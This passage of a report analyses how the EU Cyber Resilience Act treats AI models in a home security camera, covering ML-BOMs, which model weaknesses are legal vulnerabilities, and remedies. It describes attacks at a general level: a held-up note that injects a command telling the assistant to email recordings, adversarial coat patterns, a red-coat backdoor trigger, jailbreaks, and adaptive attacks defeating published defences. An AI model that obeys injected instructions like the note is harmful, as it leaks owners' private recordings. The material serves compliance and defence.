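| Language model that the camera company hosts itself | Yes, as remote processing | The program that runs it, yes; the weights, same answer as for the detector |

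The camera relies on the uniform images every time it checks for a courier, yet the SBOM could omit them while listing a harmless library that formats dates.

### How the main formats record models

The two dominant bill-of-materials formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, first appeared in 2011 and recorded software packages and their licences. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, followed in 2018 and focused on vulnerabilities. Both are now international standards, so either should count as commonly used and machine-readable.

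CycloneDX added fields for AI in version 1.5, released in June 2023. An SBOM that uses them is often called an ML-BOM. A model appears as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset as a component of type "data". The model's entry can include a "modelCard" section, which covers details such as the training method, architecture and datasets. A separate "pedigree" section can list the models that the model was derived from.

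SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has an AI profile and a Dataset profile, which are groups of fields for describing models and datasets. The model and the dataset each have their own entry, and a named relationship such as "trainedOn" connects them. A program can follow these relationships from a product to its model, and then to the model's data.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers designed these profiles. By May 2024 the working group had met 82 times with 92 participants, although only 20 people attended more than six meetings. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets, though the paper gives the total as 36 rather than 38. Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are required.

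The group favoured fields that real projects could already fill in, and left more ambitious ones for later. This makes the format easier to adopt, but a list can satisfy the standard and still omit most of what the profiles can hold. A buyer who asks a supplier for "an SPDX file" should therefore also specify which fields it must include.

### An entry for the camera's detector

The following entry would fit either format. The names and hashes are invented, and real hashes would be 64 characters long. The CRA does not name individual fields, so the last column shows what its general wording implies if weights count as software. If they do not, the CRA requires none of these rows, although the runtime still needs its own entry.

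| Field | Entry | Required if weights are software? |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | | |
| Name and version | porch-detector 2.3 | Yes |
| Producer | The camera company | Probably |
| SHA-256 hash | 4be1…90c7 | No |
| Licence | Proprietary | No |
| Used by | Camera application 5.0 | Yes |
| **Base model** | | |
| Derived from | open-detector 1.0, with its publisher's name | Arguably, as a supply chain relationship |
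| SHA-256 hash | a83f…2d15 | No |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | No |
| **Fine-tuning dataset** | | |
| Trained on | doorstep-images, March 2027 release, with its supplier's name | Probably not |
| SHA-256 hash | 71c9…e6b2 | No |
| Licence | Commercial, no resale | No |

The law does not require most of the fields that are most useful for security. The base model's hash identifies the exact file the company downloaded before fine-tuning. The dataset's hash identifies the exact images and labels, as long as it covers the images themselves, not just a list of their web addresses.

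The licences do little for security, but they show whether the company may use and modify what it downloaded.

### SBOMs, model cards and training summaries

An SBOM overlaps with two other documents about models. The first is the model card, which describes a model's intended uses, performance and limitations, usually in prose. Researchers proposed model cards in 2018, and Hugging Face later adopted them for the models on its platform. The second is the summary of training content that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) to publish.

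| | SBOM | Model card | AI Act summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Components and their relationships | Uses, performance and limitations | Main sources of training data |
| Usual author | Maker of the product | Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Who can read it | Authorities, and others if the maker agrees | Usually anyone | Anyone |
| Legal status | Compulsory under the CRA | Usually voluntary | Compulsory under the AI Act |
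| Identifies the exact files | If it includes hashes | Rarely | No |

Training summaries, model cards and software bills of materials (SBOMs) cannot replace one another. A detector that only recognises people is not a general-purpose model, so its publisher does not have to write a training summary, though the company that hosts the voice assistant's language model probably does. But a summary that names a large public dataset does not show which version the company used or whether somebody had tampered with it. An ordinary SBOM would not record that a detector performs badly at night. A model card might, but it cannot show which cameras contain that detector.

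CycloneDX makes the distinction between a model card and an SBOM less clear by putting model-card fields inside the SBOM. This is useful in practice because a separate model card can easily describe an older version of the model than the one in the product.

### Why flaw databases work better for libraries than for models

A scanner checks an SBOM by looking up each component in a database of known flaws. Suppose the SBOM lists version 4.1 of the runtime, and the database shows a flaw in every version before 4.2. The scanner reports a match, and the company installs 4.2. This works because every unmodified copy of version 4.1 contains the same code and therefore the same flaw. Standard identifiers for software packages help the scanner recognise the runtime even if two companies write its name differently.

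Matching warnings to models by name, version or file hash can fail in several ways. A company usually gives a fine-tuned model a new name, and the file has a new hash, so a warning about the original will not match either one. Converting a model to another format, or storing its weights less precisely to save space, also changes the hash. A publisher can also replace a file without changing its name or version.

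The databases also contain few entries about model weights to match against. They mainly record flaws in program code, such as the code that loads a model.

Even a correct match proves less for a model than for a software library. Every copy of a faulty library version contains the same fault, but a fine-tuned model may or may not have inherited a backdoor from its base model, as the poisoning experiments in the previous section showed. A match is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

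### What a list can do after a compromise

Suppose the publisher of open-detector 1.0 announces that an attacker replaced the file for six days in May. The name and version stayed the same, and the publisher releases the hash of the harmful file. The camera company has issued 12 versions of its detector, and its records show that all 12 derive from open-detector 1.0.

If the company recorded only names and versions, it has to suspect all 12 detectors. If it also recorded the hash of each download, it can compare those hashes with the published one and might find that three detectors came from the harmful file and nine from the genuine one. It can then find the cameras that run those three versions, return them to an earlier detector and retrain from the genuine file. Without a record linking each detector to its base model, a search for the harmful file's hash would find nothing, because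 fine-tuning gave every detector a different hash.

The same method works for a compromised dataset, with one more step. The company searches for every model it trained on the affected release, and then for every model descended from those. The list cannot show whether the tampering changed a detector's behaviour, but it greatly reduces the number of detectors to investigate.

An authority could apply this method across many companies. If 30 camera makers use the same base model, the authority could compare their SBOMs and find a shared weakness that no single maker could see. The EU-wide studies of software dependence would be a natural place to do this, but they would miss such weaknesses if manufacturers left models off their SBOMs.

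### Companies' experience so far

Ordinary SBOMs are common but often immature. In a survey by ENISA (2026), 78% of respondents said their organisations had started adopting them. This figure combines 44% with pilots or limited use, 25% with broad adoption and 9% with a mature, automated process. More respondents used CycloneDX (44%) than SPDX (29%). Another 11% used no standard format, which will be hard to reconcile with the CRA.

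The tools also make mistakes. *A Dataset of Software Bill of Materials for Evaluating SBOM Consumption Tools* (2025) describes how SBOMs had to be corrected, both automatically and by hand, to produce 46 that met a basic SPDX profile. It also reports faults in the programs that had generated them. Those SBOMs described ordinary software, where a tool can read package names from standard files. A tool that scans a folder of model weights has much less information, because a weights file need not record what data the model was trained on.

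There is less evidence about bills of materials for AI. Rajbahadur and colleagues tested their SPDX profiles by comparing them with regulations and six industry uses, interviewing ten practitioners, and running a case study at a multinational company. They report that the profiles covered the company's ethical and legal checklists and could generate parts of its model cards. This suggests that the fields are useful, but it does not show how often companies fill them in or whether the entries are accurate. The people who tested the profiles had also helped design them.

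#### Preparing an AI security product for the CRA

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of how a small Cypriot company, Clone Systems, approached the task. Six engineers began the work in October 2025. The product monitors computers for attacks, and a language model reads the alerts and chooses responses within limits set out in a "playbook".

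The team first decided what belonged to the product, then registered each part that could fail a legal requirement on its own. They used Syft to generate a software bill of materials in CycloneDX format and another tool to check the listed packages for known flaws. They registered the language-model part separately, with a model card and a hash of the playbook as evidence. The hash can reveal a change to the permitted responses but not to the model's weights.

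The team identified 30 risks, 12 of them critical, and linked them to 65 security measures. It addressed 27 of the 42 CRA objectives in its compliance software. Most of the gaps were in documentation. Engineers had often built the protection already, but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence. The supply-chain review, which included the language model, showed that the company still needed an inventory of suppliers and a regular schedule for SBOMs.

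In a rehearsal with an invented vulnerability, the team used the SBOM to trace the flaw from a listed component to the affected part of the product. The company plans to generate a new SBOM for every release instead of every audit. Updating the SBOM at every release matters even more for models, because a company may retrain one several times between audits.

The study covers only one product, and some of its authors work for the manufacturer. No notified body or outside auditor checked the results. The manufacturer's plan to self-assess the product is also doubtful because, like the camera, the product is in class I and had no harmonised standard to follow as of late July 2026. The study is better evidence of where work is needed than of whether the product complies.

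### Government guidance

The G7 agencies set out their general approach in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and followed it in May 2026 with the guidance that calls models software components. The newer document lists 50 elements in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, date, digital signature |
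| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, hash, licence, training method |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, licence, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protections, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

The guidance would cover every row of the detector's entry. A model's description includes its "lineage", such as the model it was fine-tuned from. A dataset's origin includes who collected and labelled it. The guidance also covers the outside services that a system uses, so the camera company could record its hosted assistant even without access to the weights. If the person compiling a list cannot obtain a model's file, the G7 agencies advise marking the hash as unknown. This is more useful than leaving it out because readers can then see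 what nobody has checked.

The elements are voluntary and add to those for ordinary software. The agencies considered including a system's level of autonomy, which would help in judging the damage a compromised AI agent could do, but decided against making it a separate element. They also warn that a list does not improve security by itself, and recommend connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says it expects the guidance to change as the technology develops.

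The newest baseline for ordinary software is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 29 July 2026 with partners from several countries, including France and Germany. It replaces a US document from 2021.

Germany's guideline may have more influence on the CRA. BSI, the country's cybersecurity agency, wrote it to help manufacturers prepare for cyber-resilience requirements. FOSSA, a company that sells SBOM software, expects it to at least partly shape the Commission's eventual rules. Since 2024 the guideline has required each entry to record whether the component is executable. That field would be pointless if every component had to be a program, so the German format can include a weights file, though this does not mean the CRA requires listing one.

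### Secrecy and cost

Companies have reasons to dislike detailed lists. A list of base models and datasets could show competitors how to copy a product, and the G7 elements also include training settings and the statistical properties of the data. A detailed list could also help a copyright owner bring a claim or help an attacker choose a known weakness to exploit.

The CRA addresses much of this concern by letting companies keep their SBOMs private. Under Recital 119, everyone involved in applying the law should also respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. But secrecy gives limited protection against attackers, because someone who buys the camera may be able to copy the detector and compare it with public models.

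But secrecy has a drawback for customers. A hospital that cannot find out which model its cameras use has to wait for the manufacturer to announce a problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum report in which 54% of large organisations named poor visibility into their dependencies as a key cause of cyber incidents.

As a compromise, a manufacturer could share hashes without names. A customer could compare them with the hash of a harmful file without learning anything about a private dataset. This would not hide the use of a public model, since anyone can download the model and calculate its hash. The manufacturer could instead keep the list private and promise in its contracts to answer questions about particular hashes within a day or two.

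The cost objection is strongest against long lists. Filling in 50 elements for every release would burden a small company, and some of those elements would add little to the security of a home camera. If the list had to match the current weights exactly, a camera that adjusts its weights every night would need a new hash each day. It would make more sense to list the factory weights and record that the camera changes them.

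The short entry for the detector takes much less work. Calculating a hash takes seconds, and the company knows a model's name, source and licence when it downloads the file. If the company waits five years, the publisher may have deleted the file and the engineer who chose it may have left. For that reason alone, recording the base model and the dataset from the start is worthwhile, even if a court later decides that the CRA never required it.

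## Which model weaknesses count as vulnerabilities

A good bill of materials lets the camera company find every camera that contains a suspect model. What it must do next depends on whether the law counts the model's weakness as a "vulnerability". A product can work badly, or even cause harm, without having a vulnerability in this sense.

### The legal definitions

Article 3 of the CRA, in the official text on EUR-Lex, defines three categories, each narrower than the one before.

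| Term | Meaning | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, Article 3(40) | A "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit | The manufacturer must handle it during the support period |
| Exploitable vulnerability, Article 3(41) | A vulnerability that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions" | If it is known, the product must not go on sale with it |
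| Actively exploited vulnerability, Article 3(42) | A vulnerability that, on "reliable evidence", a malicious actor has exploited in a system without its owner's permission | The manufacturer must report it |

Suppose a researcher discovers that a printed pattern makes the camera's detector miss people. If the pattern works only on image files in a laboratory, the camera may have a vulnerability, but not an exploitable one. If the researcher walks past their own camera in a coat printed with the pattern and is not detected, the vulnerability is exploitable. It becomes actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a burglar has used the pattern at somebody's house. The researcher's test does not count as active exploitation, because the researcher owned the camera and, under recital 68, manufacturers need not report flaws found through good-faith testing.

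A flaw is exploitable if somebody could use it, even if nobody has. "Known exploitable" is easy to confuse with "known exploited", an American term that Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) discuss in *Vulnerability Coordination* alongside the EU's "actively exploited".

### What makes a weakness a vulnerability

Under the broadest definition, a vulnerability is a product weakness that a cyber threat can exploit.

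The first condition is easy to meet because "susceptibility" covers more than mistakes. A model that works exactly as its designers expected can still have a vulnerability, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that all models of this kind behave the same way.

The second condition is that the weakness must belong to a product with digital elements. The detector is part of the camera, so a weakness in its weights is a weakness of the camera. Defects in weights that a publisher sells alone are probably not vulnerabilities in the legal sense until somebody builds them into a product. The language model that another company hosts for the voice assistant is not part of the camera, although the way the camera uses it is.

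The third condition depends on the definition of a cyber threat in another law, the Cybersecurity Act (European Union, 2025, consolidated version). The Act defines a cyber threat as any potential "circumstance, event or action" that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm information systems, their users or other people. This wording does not require an attacker, so read literally, it could include a power cut.

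But a threat must also be able to "exploit" the weakness, which normally means taking advantage of it, and fog cannot do that. The two narrower definitions refer to an "adversary" and a "malicious actor". The better reading is that a weakness is a vulnerability only if somebody could use it, although the definition of a threat is broad enough to make this open to some dispute.

### Seven cases

The answers below assume that the weakness affects the home camera. No court or authority has ruled on any of them.

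| Case | Is it a vulnerability? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file that runs code when loaded | Yes, if the camera would load it | Whether the weakness is in the product |
| Printed pattern that hides a person | Probably | Whether misleading the detector counts as exploiting the camera |
| Prompt injection that leaks recordings | Yes | Whether the camera itself allows the leak |
| Jailbreak that produces only offensive text | Probably not | Whether there is a threat that could exploit it |
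| Recovery of training images from weights | Probably, if it works | Whether the weights reveal anything that needed protection |
| Backdoor | Yes | Whether the weakness is in the product |
| Ordinary misclassification | No, unless somebody can take advantage of it | Whether a threat can exploit it |

#### A model file that runs code when loaded

Suppose the camera loads new weights from a pickle file without checking its signature. An attacker who can send the camera a file can then run any program on the camera. The weakness is that the camera loads pickle files from untrusted sources, which is a conventional software vulnerability whether or not the device uses machine learning.

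If only the company's engineers load such files, on their own computers, the weakness is in the company's development system, not in the camera. The risk assessment should still cover it.

A vulnerable loader may also be present but harmless. The *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* describe a router containing a software library with a memory flaw. The router never calls the faulty functions, so an attacker cannot use them, and the manufacturer may remove the library in its next regular release. A pickle loader that the camera never uses would be similar.

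#### A printed pattern that hides a person

A burglar might wear a coat with a pattern designed to lower the detector's score. Recital 51 supports calling the detector's weakness to such patterns a vulnerability, because it gives adversarial attacks as an example of "AI specific vulnerabilities". The recital concerns high-risk AI systems, but the weakness is of the same kind in an ordinary camera.

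A burglar who can use the pattern to suppress alerts at will has interfered with one of the camera's main functions, and the CRA's definition of a security-related incident includes damage to a product's ability to protect the integrity of its "data or functions". A manufacturer could object that the burglar has not broken into anything, and that hiding behind a hedge would have worked just as well. But a hedge blocks the camera's view, which depends on where the owner installed it. With the pattern, the burglar is plainly visible in the picture and only the detector fails.

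It is harder to decide whether the vulnerability is exploitable. An adversary must be able to use it "effectively", and a pattern that works on a still image may fail when the coat creases or the light changes. Suppose the pattern fools the detector in 80% of frames, and the camera checks ten frames as the burglar approaches. If the frames were independent, the burglar would escape detection in all ten about 11% of the time, or about 90% of the time if the pattern worked in 99% of frames. Successive frames resemble each other, so the true chance of escaping is probably higher in both cases. The company would need to test people walking past a real camera, since tests on single images could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

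#### A prompt injection that leaks recordings

Suppose the company lets the assistant read out delivery notes that visitors hold up to the camera. An attacker holds up a note telling the assistant to send yesterday's recordings to an email address, and the camera sends them.

The camera has failed to keep its user's data confidential, which Annex I requires it to do. The weakness is in the camera, not in the hosted language model, which is a separate service and only produced text. The camera turned that text into a command and sent the recordings without requiring the owner's approval. If the attacker had instead obtained conversations stored on the provider's servers, without using any weakness in the camera, the vulnerability would have been in the provider's service.

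#### A jailbreak that produces only offensive text

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to violate its maker's restrictions. If the camera's owner uses one to make the assistant insult them, the assistant is susceptible to jailbreaks, but a threat is hard to identify. The owner asked for the insult, nobody else's data is at risk, and the camera works as before.

The FAQs describe people who hack their own devices "for fun" as misusing them. A manufacturer must warn users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant cybersecurity risks, but an insult from a model is unlikely to create such a risk.

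The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) protects systems and the people who depend on them, and not every restriction a manufacturer builds in is a security measure, so a jailbreak is not always a vulnerability. The best argument for counting even a harmless jailbreak is that it defeats a protection, much as a password bypass does, and may show the way to something worse. If a jailbreak let a visitor delete a camera's recordings, the camera would have a vulnerability because of the deletion. If a stranger could make the camera shout abuse at a child, the case would be harder, since the definition of a cyber threat includes harm to users.

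#### Recovery of training images from weights

An attacker might buy a camera, copy the detector's weights and try to reconstruct its training photographs. This would fail with the toy detector from earlier in the report. Its weights were 0.6 and −0.2, so picture A, with measurements 2 and 1, scored 1. Measurements of 3 and 4 also give a score of 1, as do infinitely many other pairs, so the attacker cannot tell which pair was in the training data. A large model, however, has far more weights and can sometimes memorise individual examples.

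If an attacker can reliably extract a recognisable face from the weights, the camera contains that face for the purposes of confidentiality. The company could argue that the camera cannot leak the photographs because it does not contain them, which is true of the toy detector but not of a model that allows such extraction.

The weakness can be a vulnerability even if the person in the photograph never owned the camera, because the definition of a cyber threat includes harm to "other persons". Recovering the photographs would reveal little if they were already public, so the company should consider both how well recovery works and how sensitive the images are.

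#### A backdoor

The camera has a vulnerability if someone has tampered with the training data so that the detector misses anyone in a red coat. The weakness is in the product, and an attacker can exploit it by wearing a red coat. The definition does not depend on how a weakness arose, so it doesn't matter that someone planted this one deliberately.

A backdoor is also likely to be exploitable, since attackers usually choose triggers that work in practice. But the company may not know it exists, and the ban on selling a product with such a vulnerability applies only once the vulnerability is "known", even though it is present from the first day of sale.

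#### An ordinary misclassification

The detector sometimes mistakes a cat for a person or misses a resident who is carrying a large box. If nobody can cause or predict these errors, nobody can exploit them, so they are not vulnerabilities.

A model's error can become a vulnerability if an attacker can trigger it on purpose. Suppose a security camera's person detector misses one person in 20 at random. A burglar gains little from knowing this, because the camera will probably still raise the alarm. But if the detector misses almost everyone who carries an open umbrella, a burglar can carry one to avoid detection. The company may have caused both faults innocently, by using too few training pictures.

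### Security, safety and quality

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) uses "security" to mean preventing failures that adversaries cause, and "safety" to mean preventing failures from accidents, design flaws and other non-adversarial causes. The CRA makes a similar distinction. Under its recital 50 and Article 11, safety risks that the CRA does not cover fall under other EU product laws or, if none applies, the General Product Safety Regulation.

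A fault is a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it, whatever kind of harm results. A camera that overheats and burns a child has a safety fault. If an attacker can make it overheat by sending it commands, it also has a vulnerability, and Article 13(2) requires the company to consider the effect on users' health and safety. A leak of recordings is a security failure even if it injures nobody.

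Many model faults, such as a camera's false alarms for cats, are not vulnerabilities, although the product's owner may be entitled to a refund under consumer law. If every error counted as a vulnerability, the company would have to assess thousands of misread pictures as possible attacks, which would make the serious vulnerabilities harder to find.

However, a company should not classify a fault as a quality problem merely because its engineers found it while measuring accuracy. The umbrella problem would first appear as a poor score on one group of test pictures. Someone with security experience needs to check whether an intruder could reproduce such results.

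### Selling products with a known weakness

Under point (2)(a) of Annex I, Part I, products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". If a software library is faulty, the company can install the corrected version before selling the product. Compliance is much harder for models, because image detectors are generally susceptible to adversarial examples and language models to prompt injection, and nobody has a complete fix for either.

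#### When a vulnerability is known

The CRA does not define "known". In its draft guidance of March 2026, the European Commission treats an exploitable vulnerability as known if it appears in a prominent public database, such as the European vulnerability database or the CVE list, a widely used international catalogue. It may also be known because a researcher told the manufacturer privately, the manufacturer's own tests revealed it, or reliable media reported it prominently.

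A report alone does not establish that a product has a vulnerability. The manufacturer has to investigate whether the flaw is real and affects its own product, and may take a limited time to do so. A paper about a pattern that defeats another company's detector should therefore prompt the camera company to test its camera, but it does not prove that the camera has the same vulnerability.

The relevant moment is when the product reaches the market. In the FAQs' example, somebody discovers a flaw in a laptop that is already in a shop. The manufacturer does not have to fix the laptop before it is sold to the final user, but may have to provide an update once the user starts it.

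The ban applies to each camera when the company supplies it, but to an app version only when the company first releases that version. If a researcher publishes a working pattern in March 2028, the company must take it into account before supplying a camera in April, but not before providing further downloads of an app version it first released in January.

#### The strict reading

On a strict reading, the ban would cover many products that contain models. The argument for the voice assistant runs as follows:

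1. The camera is susceptible to prompt injection, and a susceptibility is enough for a vulnerability.
2. Attackers can use prompt injection under ordinary conditions, so the vulnerability is exploitable.
3. Specialist publications have reported the problem widely, so it is known.
4. The company cannot remove it, so it cannot sell the camera.

The wording gives this argument some support, because "without" sounds absolute. Point (2)(b), on secure default settings, lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, but point (2)(a) has no such exception. Recital 64 also provides that manufacturers should be able to deviate from the essential requirements only for tailor-made products.

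There is also a policy argument that a ban would push companies to use models only where they can secure them. Ludvigsen argues that when developers use language models for security infrastructure, the models' inherent weaknesses conflict with good security practice and legal duties. The proposed solutions include adding separate protective systems around the model and, in some situations, not using language models at all.

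#### The risk-based reading

The alternative is that a manufacturer must judge the vulnerability in the particular product, with its protections in place. Several parts of the text favour this reading:

- Point (2) begins with the words "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", which qualify everything in the list, including the ban.
- A vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively in practice. The FAQs suggest considering how much access an attacker needs and whether other protections already prevent the attack. In one example, an attacker can bypass a smartphone's password check only by physically tampering with the phone, perhaps with a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that this vulnerability is not exploitable.
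- Recital 54 refers to known exploitable vulnerabilities "that might have an impact on the security of those products".
- The legislators could have written a broader ban. Under Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Act, the European Union designs certification schemes to verify that products "do not contain known vulnerabilities", without the word "exploitable".

Recital 51 is perhaps the best argument that a general susceptibility to data poisoning and adversarial attacks is not enough to keep a product off the market. Under the recital, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should take such attacks into account in their risk assessments, and Article 12 sets out how those systems can comply. These provisions would have little point if general susceptibility were enough to exclude a product.

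The European Commission's draft guidance calls the ban a "risk-based obligation" and leaves the manufacturer to decide whether it can sell the product securely or must first fix a newly discovered vulnerability. The manufacturer should consider how severe the vulnerability is, how easily an attacker could use it and what harm could follow. The Cybersecurity Coalition lists no change to this passage among the differences it found between the draft and final guidance.

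The phrase "where applicable" may not support all of this. It could mean only that a manufacturer decides whether the requirement applies to a type of product, not that it may knowingly sell one with an exploitable flaw. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), asked for guidance that good vulnerability handling can be sufficient protection when a manufacturer cannot update products remotely before sale. The request suggests that the industry was not confident the text already allowed this.

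#### Applying the risk-based reading

The risk-based reading is probably right, but it gives companies less freedom than they might hope. Consider two cameras that use the same language model:

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Send recordings to any address | Change the volume and answer questions |
| Check on its commands | None | The camera accepts only a fixed list |
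| Likely result of a prompt injection | An attacker obtains recordings | The volume changes |
| Known exploitable vulnerability? | Yes, once the company knows that the attack works | Probably not |

The two assistants are equally susceptible, but only camera A gives an attacker a practical way to steal recordings. Its maker should not sell it in that state, and the fact that every language model has the same weakness would not be a defence. The maker could remove the function or require the owner to confirm each request in an app.

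Anyone can try to guess a password, but that does not make a login page unlawful, because the manufacturer can limit the number of attempts. This comparison works well for camera B, whose design limits what an attack can achieve, but not for camera A, because asking the model to refuse suspicious requests puts no comparable limit on how often an attacker will succeed.

The detector is a harder case because detecting people is one of the camera's main purposes, so the company cannot remove the function. Adding an independent motion sensor or retraining the model on pictures of known patterns would reduce the harm. If a widely available printed coat still defeated the camera almost every time, the company would struggle to call the remaining risk acceptable, especially if it advertised the camera as protection against burglars.

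### How AI companies draw the line

Companies already have to decide which reports about their models to treat as security problems. Many publish disclosure policies, which explain how outsiders can report flaws, and some run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors, selected from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine categories.

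The researchers found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors, or 36%. About 40% ran bug bounties. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned weaknesses specific to AI. The researchers counted how often those policies explicitly accepted or excluded each type:

| Weakness | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
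| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Inferring facts about the training data | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are small, so one more policy could change some of the percentages considerably, but the general pattern is clearer. Vendors accepted 91% of the weaknesses they described by the security goal at stake, such as access to data or the integrity of a system. They were much less willing to accept reports about the content of a model's output. This broadly agrees with the analysis of the seven cases, in which the leaked recordings were clearly a vulnerability and the offensive text probably was not.

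#### Reasons for excluding a weakness

The vendors' reasons are a less reliable guide to the law than their lists. Eight vendors excluded weaknesses with no demonstrable security impact, which fits the legal requirement that a threat could exploit the weakness. Five excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently. Reproducibility is somewhat relevant to whether an adversary could use a weakness "effectively", but an attack that works one time in ten can still be effective if the attacker can keep trying.

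Seven vendors excluded behaviour they expected from a model. The CRA has no such exception, because an expected weakness can still be a "susceptibility". Two vendors excluded problems they could not patch, and OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly". A weakness can meet the definition even if the company cannot fix it, though this affects what the company should do about it. Another four vendors accepted certain weaknesses as low-risk, which is close to the risk-based reading if the assessment is sound.

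Google excluded jailbreaks, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is a good legal argument in a case like the insulted camera owner's, but the second would not help a company whose product let a jailbreak expose somebody else's data.

#### What the policies leave out

A bug bounty policy mainly determines which reports a company will reward, so the company may still address problems that the policy excludes. Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI, that directed reports about AI to a separate, unpaid channel. A company may also fix problems that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities.

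The policies also do not closely match the harms the public hears about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents involving these vendors in a public database, yet only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which may exaggerate visible problems and miss hidden data thefts. Most of these incidents would probably also count as safety or quality problems under the CRA, rather than vulnerabilities, so a company that wants to hear about them needs a way to receive reports that fall outside its security policy.

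The study covers policy changes up to August 2025, and its sample consists mostly of companies for which AI is a main product. A camera maker that uses another company's model may be less prepared. Of the model providers studied, 48% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies, well above the rate for other vendors. Piao and colleagues suggest this may be partly because application makers do not control the models they use. A researcher who fools the camera's assistant may not know which company made its language model, and the camera company may be the only one they can report the problem to.

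## Fixing, disclosing and reporting model vulnerabilities

During the support period, the camera company must handle every vulnerability it knows of in its product, even if nobody has exploited it (Annex I, Part II). It has to report only actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Article 14). The reporting duties already apply, and the handling duties begin on 11 December 2027.

### Handling a vulnerability step by step

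The manufacturer first has to identify and document the vulnerability. A model has no faulty line of code to point to, as ordinary software usually does, so the manufacturer should document the behavior it can reproduce by recording the input, the exact model and settings, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded. These counts matter because a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

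The manufacturer must then "address and remediate" the vulnerability without delay, in relation to the risk it poses. This does not always require a patch. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's summary of the European Commission's questions and answers, lists mitigations, configuration guidance and advisories as possible remedies.

The European Union also requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance of July 2026 has a new section on this duty, under which manufacturers must regularly consider whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for new tests. This matters for models because a detector can pass a test on the same 500 attack pictures every month while attackers move on to other patterns. According to the European Commission's FAQs, the manufacturer must also update its risk assessment if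 a test reveals something relevant.

After releasing a security update, the company must publish a description of the vulnerability, the affected products, the severity and impact, and what users should do. It may wait until users have had a chance to install the update if earlier publication would do more harm than good. This exception works poorly for shared models. If a trigger works on the camera and on 20 other products built on the same base model, the company may wait for its own users to update, but the text does not mention users of the other products. The company can reduce the danger by describing the attack's effect without publishing the trigger, since the duty to describe the vulnerability does not require it to supply a working attack.

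The company must have a coordinated disclosure policy and give outsiders a contact point for reporting flaws. The contact point must not rely only on automated tools, so a chatbot alone would not be enough.

Finally, the company must distribute its security updates with a message explaining what users need to do. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. For a detector, this means keeping available every set of weights it issued as a security fix.

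### Comparing the remedies

The camera company has several ways to respond to a prompt injection that leaks recordings, or to a printed pattern that hides a burglar.

| Remedy | On the camera | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Reject notes that look like commands, or pictures containing a known pattern | Attackers can reword the note or redraw the pattern |
| Restricted permissions | Require the owner's approval before the assistant sends a recording | Does nothing for the detector |
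| Fine-tuning | Train the current detector further on pictures of the attack | Can cause new errors |
| Full retraining | Train again from the start, without the suspect data | Slow, and impossible without the original data |
| Replacement | Switch to another base model | The new model has weaknesses of its own |
| Withdrawal of a function | Stop the assistant reading notes | Users lose something they paid for |

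A company can combine these measures. It might withdraw the note-reading function within hours, add an approval step within weeks and then restore the function. It has fewer options for the detector, because disabling it would remove one of the security camera's main purposes.

#### How well defences hold

Filters and special training that perform well in their designers' tests often fail against an attacker who knows about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence instead of reusing a fixed list, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. A company that tests its filter only on old attacks will probably overestimate how well it works.

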